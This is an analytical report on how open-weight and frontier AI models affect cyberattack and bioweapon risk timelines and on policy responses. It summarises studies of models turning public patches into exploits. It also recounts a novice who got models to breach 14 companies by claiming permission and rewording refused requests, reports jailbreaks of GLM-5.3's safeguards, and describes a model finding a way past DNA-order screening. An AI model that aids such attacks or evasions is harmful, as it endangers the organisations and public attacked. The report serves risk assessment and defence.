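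The first group included few power, water or healthcare organisations, and most of those that joined did so in June. That gave them a head start of about three to five months, although they run much of the equipment that is slowest to update.

Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that such models had arrived.

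OpenAI has its own early-access programme, Daybreak. In June it also announced Patch the Planet, which it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software (Uren 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

### The backlog of fixes

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 flaws and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

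Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, looked at the records again about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of findings had risen to 26,153, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, but its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to check its claims.

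Based on its first checks, Anthropic estimated that it would end up with nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws in open-source code. Maintainers would need eight years to fix them all at a rate of 202 every five months, or almost four years at a rate of 421 every five months. Both estimates are probably too high, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to respond. Even so, both estimates far exceed a head start of five to seven months.

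Companies that fix their own code are much faster because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer that each flaw is real. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Much of the open-source delay therefore comes from checking and reporting flaws, and a model that is better at finding them adds to that work.

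### Why a fix starts the attacker's clock

A fix changes the program at the point where the flaw was, so publishing it shows attackers where to look. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when users install it. Attackers used to need weeks of specialist work to turn a fix into an attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

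Those examples come from Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, who tested how much AI models shorten the work. They gave Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of the 18. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 built one.

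Xiao and colleagues then used 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Microsoft keeps the kernel's source code secret, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview still built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, while the other models built none. The eight attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

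Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, ran a similar test with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, giving it only information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Mozilla describes its security fixes as routine improvements until they ship, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the model identified which changes mattered.

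| Target | Model | Successes | Cost of each | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, June | Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 fixes | Not published | Running the attacker's code in the engine alone |
| Windows kernel, June | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 fixes | About $2,000 | Full control, starting from an ordinary account |
| Firefox, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 of 6 releases | About $1,000 | Stealing a file from a visitor's computer |

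The rows aren't directly comparable. In the June tests, Mythos Preview had to exploit particular flaws, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix in each release. But GLM-5.3 was tested on the complete browser with its protections on, and the June Firefox test was not run that way.

The $1,000 is the cost of repeating an attack after somebody has worked out how to run the model. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, some of it on building a realistic test environment that a real attacker might not need. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and never broke in. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks may cost more.

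### How fast is fast enough?

For the flaws in the June study, Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship a fix after publishing it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have 17 days to use it, plus however long users take to restart their browsers. If every fix went into the next weekly release instead, those 17 days would shrink to an average of less than two.

Even a short gap between publishing a fix and shipping it may not help much when there are many fixes. At April's rate of 14 a day, Mozilla would have about 25 unshipped fixes, on average, that had been public for more than two days, and an attacker needs only one or two useful ones. Firefox was already releasing an update about once a week when GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

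Windows users wait longer for fixes. Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to get a fix to 90% of machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight attacks before any machine received the update.

Companies often install fixes for the most dangerous flaws first, which is sensible only if the flaws are rated correctly. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

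Keeping a fix private is also harder than it used to be. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier quotes a software developer whose AI agents used a rough idea of what a flaw was about to find it before the fix was public. Open-source projects usually discuss a flaw privately among several groups before they announce it, so a leaked hint could let attackers start looking for the flaw before anyone has a fix to install.

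### What happens as both sides invest more

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, the extra investment helps attackers while the total is low and defenders once it is high enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, attributes this partly to the fact that defenders have to look for every flaw, while an attacker can use any that they miss.

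A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a proportion *p* of them. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws, but the defender has fixed a proportion *p* of those, which leaves

100*p*(1 − *p*)

for the attacker to use. This number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls.

The formula assumes that the machine has every fix. A machine with no fixes is open to the flaws the attacker found and to those the defender found and published. If the attacker can exploit every published flaw, the total is 100(1 − (1 − *p*)²).

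| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, machine with every fix | Usable flaws, machine with no fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

Better tools eventually make the updated machine safer, but a machine that doesn't get updates only becomes less safe. The last column is too pessimistic, since Mythos Preview could exploit fewer than half of the fixes in the June study, but better models would exploit a larger share.

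Early access lets defenders find more flaws before attackers catch up. If attackers find 10% of 100 flaws and defenders find 50%, attackers have five usable flaws, compared with nine if defenders also find only 10%. Once attackers find 50% too, they have 25 usable flaws if the two sides' discoveries are independent. The discoveries probably aren't independent, because similar models tend to find similar flaws. If both sides found the same half, attackers would have no flaws left to use on an updated machine. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so different searchers do find some of the same flaws, though 18 is a small fraction of the ledger.

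The Firefox results suggest that the number of flaws defenders were finding was still rising when 2026 began. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws early in the year, and Mythos Preview then found 271 more, so the earlier search had missed most of the flaws. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. The unpublished flaw used in the October attacks also suggests that it had not finished, unless code added since the spring introduced the flaw. If later, stronger models find fewer flaws in the same code than Mythos Preview did, discoveries in Firefox will probably have peaked.

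The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but new code adds flaws, and rewriting old code in safer programming languages can remove entire classes of them. Xiao and colleagues consider such rewriting a more lasting solution than faster patching.

### Can defenders win?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Holley argues that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that a team with good enough tools can work through them. The argument fits Firefox well, because Mozilla owns the code, writes the fixes and sends the updates itself.

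The software blogger jyn argued in September that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, because the difficult part is getting fixes onto machines. Critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update that avoids downtime. A fix for the latest version of Linux does not help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012.

The worked example supports Holley for some systems and jyn for others. Holley is probably right about browsers, phones and online services, whose makers can update nearly every copy within days, although the October attacks show that even browsers can be updated too slowly. But jyn is right about equipment on yearly maintenance, because a head start of five to seven months can't protect most of it, however many flaws the makers find. Xiao and colleagues note that attacks based on published fixes have historically done most of their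 damage to systems that are slow or difficult to update. Industrial controls and medical devices are typical examples.

Early access also creates more work for the people who install patches. In June 2026, notable organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). An IT department with the same staff as last year has to test and install many more urgent updates, in days rather than weeks.

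### Attacks so far

Few real attacks using open-weight models have been publicly reported. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But a security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found so far was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

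A better-documented case involved closed models. Uren describes a report by OALABS, a security research group, on a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He had little skill, and left his CV on a hacked computer he was using to launch attacks. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out the technical details. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten of his requests, and he got past every objection by rewording the request.

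Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. Nobody has tested this, but both models the man used date from late 2025, and open models have since matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber tests.

GLM-5.3 is a more serious test of whether open release leads to attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it. Blanco takes this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers it an argument against banning open models.

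It is decent evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, because an attack that shut down hospitals or banks would have been noticed. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and a model run on a private machine leaves no records with a provider. OALABS knew so much about the man in Addis Ababa only because it obtained his working files. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and many of the industrial systems that are slowest to update will stay exposed until well into 2027.

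Open models help defenders too. After OpenAI accidentally attacked the AI company Hugging Face while testing a model, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself because closed models had failed to help, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Safeguards that don't distinguish attackers from defenders can slow both down.

Laboratory results are an uncertain guide to how many attacks will succeed. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and none of the security software that a well-run company would have. Besides building an exploit, a real attacker has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A model that completes "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts would probably do much worse against a bank with a good security team. But the careless beginner in the OALABS report got into 14 real companies with models that were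 no longer the best available.

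## Biology: why cheap model knowledge is only part of the timing

A criminal with a model that can break into networks needs little else except a computer and a target. Making a dangerous pathogen takes DNA, equipment and laboratory skills as well as knowledge, and a downloaded model supplies only the knowledge. A forecast for biology therefore has to estimate when each of these inputs will become available.

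If every input is necessary, the capability arrives when the last one becomes available. For example, if good advice becomes freely available in 2026 and another necessary input only in 2029, the capability arrives in 2029. It would still arrive in 2029 if the advice came a year earlier.

| Input | Recent trend | What to base a forecast on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from general models | Costs fall 5- to 13-fold a year, and open models follow closed ones within months | A cost curve and the open-weight lag |
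| Biological design models | Universities often publish them openly from the start | Release dates |
| DNA made to order | Prices fell by about a quarter a year until the late 2010s, then stalled | A cost curve with wide error bars, plus the rules on who may buy |
| Laboratory equipment | No consistent price record | Today's prices |
| Practical skill | Takes weeks to years of practice | Trials in real laboratories |

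Cheaper models also do little to reduce the total cost of a project. If an ordinary laboratory project costs $1,000 in model use and $20,000 in materials, equipment and wages, making the model ten times cheaper reduces the total by about 4%.

But the inputs can partly replace one another. Better advice prevents failed attempts, so people need less material and practice, and a company that runs experiments for customers can replace having a laboratory. The best check on any forecast is therefore to test what people can do with a model.

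### What the models know

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. It has 322 questions, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Scores are low because an answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement in a list.

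*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in their own fields. A year later, SecureBio (2026), the nonprofit that co-developed the test, found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54% for the flagship model that OpenAI released in June 2026. Scores rose by only about ten points in 14 months, but this slow pace hardly affects the forecast because o3 had already outscored nearly all the experts.

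SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web. Open models lag by a similar amount in general ability, so they had probably reached o3's level of virology knowledge by the end of 2025.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result measures the model's caution rather than its knowledge of biology.

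Some developers of open models now run biology tests themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new open model, Beam, with twelve others, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". A jury of three of those twelve models grades some of the tests, which could distort the comparison if models give higher scores to answers like their own.

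A developer can remove some biological knowledge before publishing a model. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment, Deep Ignorance, in which researchers filtered material related to biological risk out of the training data of small models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological risk. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, they did much worse than unfiltered models. But they could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Filtering would therefore hinder a beginner, who doesn't know what to look up, more than an expert.

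### From answering questions to choosing experiments

Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. Supplying such a hint usually takes an expert.

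Other tests can make models look more useful than they are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can pass some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as a sequence's length. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, partly because the tidy charts in published papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are.

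### Uplift on written and computer tasks

AI models greatly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, either with models or without.

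Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best results. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

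The study is small, particularly the part without scientists. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. These problems could change the size of the effect but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

### Uplift in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which had a very different result. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them the techniques.

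The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
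| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters overestimated both the novices' ability and the benefit of the models. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching.

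So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also lasted only 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work, so it is weak evidence of what a determined person could do in a year. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

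### Was it the advice or the hands?

The trial alone doesn't show whether participants failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models misled them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the chat records and lab notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right pieces, but many had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong. In their last attempts, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the hands-on success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

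Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so bad advice was a large part of the problem, but far from all of it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. Increasing the completion rate for the whole sequence by the same factor would raise it from 5% to about 11%, less than half of what forecasters had expected. Even this estimate may be too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

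### What the difference does to a forecast

Both uplift studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why the effect was about fourfold on the written test and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The two numbers measure different things, so their ratio isn't a general conversion factor between written and laboratory results. But a forecaster who uses a written test to estimate when novices will be able to do the laboratory work will get a date that is too early, possibly by years.

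Laboratory success needs its own forecast, and confirming that a model improves it will take a large trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and 13.2% succeed with one, a trial needs about 630 participants for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A trial with 300 participants, as in the earlier sample question, would fail to detect the doubling about half the time.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that forecasters also treat the two kinds of evidence differently. *AI and Biological Risk* gives the survey's median estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 100,000 people or causes more than $1 trillion in damage.

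| Supposed AI capability | Biologists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Matches a top team of experts on the VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Helps 10% of non-experts make an influenza virus, and passes two other practical tests | 2.3% | 3% |

The biologists attributed most of the increase to the written result alone. The superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated that the written result would less than double the risk, while practical success would multiply it by eight. These are opinions about events without close precedents, so the contrast between the rows is more informative than the percentages.

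*AI and Biological Risk* predicted in 2025 that models would be able to help novices acquire and use known biological weapons by late that year, and help experts develop new ones by late 2026. The laboratory trial ended too early to test either prediction.

### Biological design models

Specialised design models work on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. They matter mainly to someone who wants to make something new, since copying a known organism requires no new design.

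These models often have no open-weight lag. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool, as open-source software in December 2025. It is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that used to require several models, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit.

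Such a tool is therefore already cheap to use, and the remaining cost is testing what it produces. In the work on viruses that infect bacteria, expert researchers made nearly 300 AI-designed genomes to get 16 that worked. Igiogbe (2026) explains in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that the researchers used a well-studied virus as a template and built only the most promising designs. An amateur working with a less familiar organism would have no such template and would find it much harder to tell which designs were promising.

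General models could lower this barrier by operating the design tools for the user. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on every protein-design task it did not refuse. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from their papers, and its versions averaged 82% of the originals' performance. Keeping a design tool's weights private therefore gives limited protection once its method is public.

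### The price of DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In round numbers, gene-length DNA cost $10 per base (one letter of the genetic code) in 2000, $1 in 2007 and 8 cents in 2018. The price fell 28% a year until 2007 and 21% a year after that, so an exponential describes those 18 years fairly well.

Prices then nearly stopped falling. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2018 would have expected about 1.6 cents in 2024, but typical list prices were still 7 to 9 cents, about five times as much. The random-walk method, with volatility taken from the relationship across technologies and an allowance for autocorrelation, gives a 95% range of a factor of 5.5 above or below the forecast, which just includes the actual price.

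The cost of reading DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of writing it. Sequencing a human-sized genome became about 190,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, while synthesis became little more than 100 times cheaper. A sequencing machine can read a fragment many times and average out the mistakes, but a synthesis company has to deliver a correct molecule. If each added base is right 99.5% of the time, 37% of strands 200 bases long have no errors, but fewer than 1% of strands 1,000 bases long do. Companies therefore make short strands, join them and check the result, and the cost of these steps has fallen more slowly than the cost of the chemistry.

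Price, though, stopped being the main obstacle to misuse some time ago. At 8 cents a base, 10,000 bases cost $800, compared with $100,000 in 2000. It matters more whether a company checks the order and refuses to fill it. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that many suppliers don't belong to the industry group whose members agree to screen orders, and that the law puts little pressure on them to do so.

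Models may also learn to get around screening. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio considered the method inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. If open models lag by about six months, one could have the same ability around the end of 2026, and users could remove its refusals.

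### Equipment and skill

No one has a consistent price record for a small biology laboratory, so forecasters can't fit a trend to its cost. Second-hand machines and shared community laboratories make some equipment affordable, but there is no evidence that laboratory costs are falling nearly as fast as AI costs.

Skill depends on time more than money. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down, by how long it takes to learn:

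- basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor, or weeks without one
- following a whole protocol and recognising common failures take weeks to months
- adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years
- diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

The laboratory trial supports the first part of this scale. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, a skill many people had expected to be difficult to learn without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so learning individual techniques is not enough to complete it.

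Automation could eventually let people buy laboratory work that they lack the skill to do themselves. SecureBio tests whether models can write the code that makes a laboratory robot carry out an experiment, and GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on its set of these computer-based tasks. If automated laboratories become common, forecasters can track the prices of their services. The companies that run them could also inspect customers' orders. NTI still considers it a significant constraint that AI can compute more than it can carry out in a laboratory.

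### How close are novices?

Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that freely downloadable models would soon match Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help to novices. His prediction about model ability was very probably right, given how close GLM-5.2 was to much newer closed models a year later. Adler allowed that materials might be a bigger bottleneck than expected, but thought it unwise to rely on that.

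Jia and colleagues go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and even secondary-school students learn to engineer bacteria. On this view, bad advice was a large part of what held novices back in 2025, and newer models have fixed much of it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even government programmes struggled, because the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together and did not transfer easily to others. These cases are good evidence that money and documents are not enough, but weaker evidence that AI help would be insufficient too, since none of those groups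 had an adviser that could answer questions at every step.

The two views make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run with harmless organisms:

| Observation | If novices are close | If skill and materials are the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory trial with 2026 models | Completion at least doubles | Early steps go faster, but few more people finish |
| Causes of failure | Most failures disappear as advice improves | People with a correct plan still fail |
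| A year of practice instead of eight weeks | Most persistent people finish | Completion stays low |
| Participants must obtain materials and set up a laboratory | Most manage it | Many never start the first experiment |

Only the second row has data so far, and they fit neither view well. About two-thirds of those who failed the DNA task had an unworkable plan, which better models should make less common. But more than half of the people with a workable plan also failed. Novices are probably closer to succeeding than the trial's 5% completion rate suggests, but further away than the written tests suggest.

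Trained biologists already have the skills and can recognise bad advice. SecureBio's experts thought GPT-5.5 might still help experienced people, although its tendency to give concepts while withholding practical details probably limited its value to novices. A forecast for trained biologists, a much smaller group, should therefore use an earlier date.

### Defences that take years

Defences against a new disease take much longer to put in place than the six months or so by which open-weight models usually lag the frontier. COVID-19 is the best recent guide to how long those defences take.

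| Defence | What takes the time | Recent experience |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Getting every supplier to do it | Leading companies have screened voluntarily since 2009 |
| Detection | Building a network that tests sewage or patients | Years to build |
| Masks and respirators | Building factories and filling warehouses | Months of shortages in 2020 |
| Vaccines | Trials, manufacturing and delivery | 11 months from genome to first authorisation, and nearly two years to reach half the world |
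| Treatments | Finding a drug and testing it | 10 months for the first new antibody treatment, and 23 months for the antiviral pill Paxlovid |

The vaccine was developed exceptionally fast, and it built on years of earlier research into related viruses and the same vaccine technology. In 2021, the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they meet that goal, manufacturing and delivering billions of doses will take many more months.

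Early detection saves valuable time, but less than one might expect. If a monitoring system detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease, instead of one in 100, it gains 3.3 doublings, or ten days if infections double every three days. Protective equipment can work immediately if it is already stockpiled. In early 2020, however, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

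A software patch is much easier to deploy than a vaccine, because copying it costs almost nothing and it removes the flaw from each updated machine. A vaccine maker has to prove its product is safe, then manufacture and deliver every dose. Even then, the protection may fade or the virus may change.

Early access to a model also helps a vaccine maker less than it helped Mozilla, because nobody can finish a vaccine against an unknown pathogen. Defenders can use the months before an open release only for measures that work against many diseases, such as screening, detection, respirators and adaptable vaccine factories, and most of those take years to put in place.

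Defenders in biology have had more time than the open-weight lag implies, because attackers also need inputs that become available later than knowledge. By Toner's count, the adaptation buffer for known pathogens began in early 2025. If the laboratory results still hold for the open models of December 2026, the buffer has lasted nearly two years and has not ended. In spring 2026, more than a year into the buffer, NTI described a US bill as the first serious bipartisan one to make DNA screening compulsory.

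## Using the time: restricting access or preparing defences

Governments can prepare for a dangerous capability by keeping it away from people who would misuse it, or by making misuse less damaging. They can do both, but people who study AI policy disagree about which deserves most of the effort. A forecast is relevant to this disagreement because it shows how long a restriction would have to last and how quickly it would lose its effect.

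### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should control AI that could help terrorists much as they control the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose three kinds of control:

- **Compute security.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient. Inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could check their own location and shut down if smuggled.
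- **Information security.** Developers would protect model weights against terrorists and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states as well.
- **Safeguards.** Models would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA companies screen orders.

Publishing a model's weights defeats most of this, so they also suggest an international ban on openly releasing models as capable as an expert virologist. They think rival powers could agree to one, because no government gains from terrorists having such a model. But a ban that used written tests to set the threshold would probably come too late, since open models seem to have reached that level by the end of 2025. A threshold based on success in a laboratory might still be in time.

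Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict only technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in this category because a pathogen copies itself while people are still developing a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure, where equipment can go unpatched for years because it has to keep running or because the company that wrote its software has closed.

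### Why restrictions wear off

Toner accepts that one attack could be catastrophic, but expects a serious attempt at permanent nonproliferation to fail and to damage freedom. As a given capability gets cheaper, the authorities have to watch more people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, within four years of GPT-3's release, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

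A restriction that raises the cost of training a model causes a delay that lasts only until falling costs cancel out the increase. If the restriction multiplies the cost by *k*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the delay is ln(*k*)/ln(*r*) years. Doubling the cost causes a six-month delay if costs fall fourfold a year, and a delay of less than three months at the 22-fold rate estimated for developers who were catching up between 2023 and 2025. To hold a capability back for five years, a restriction would have to raise the cost about 1,000-fold at the slower rate and five million-fold at the faster one. Even then, the delay would end as soon as somebody published a model with that capability.

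Part of the disagreement is about how long restrictions should last. Toner favours modest delays and has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two. Others, including Hendrycks and colleagues, want lasting prevention.

### Should resilience come first?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, the barrier would fail, and a society that had relied on it would be badly prepared. They think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They would rather use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, pay people to report flaws in more kinds of software, and improve the screening of DNA orders.

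Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and they became a core tool of defence even though anyone can download them. The precedent fits finding flaws better than exploiting them. Somebody still has to turn a crash into an attack, and Claude Mythos Preview improved most at building attacks.

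Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. This difficulty is also a problem for their proposal, because a government that is bad at preparing will waste whatever time it has.

Preparation can also fail when governments try. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for biology, where defences take years and a single failure could kill huge numbers of people. It is weak for browsers, which get fixes quickly. Factory controllers are in between, since restrictions would help but would have to last more than a year.

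### How societies adapt

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI model to damage into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restrictions act on development and diffusion. Adaptation reduces the damage from the later stages, regardless of which models exist or who has them.

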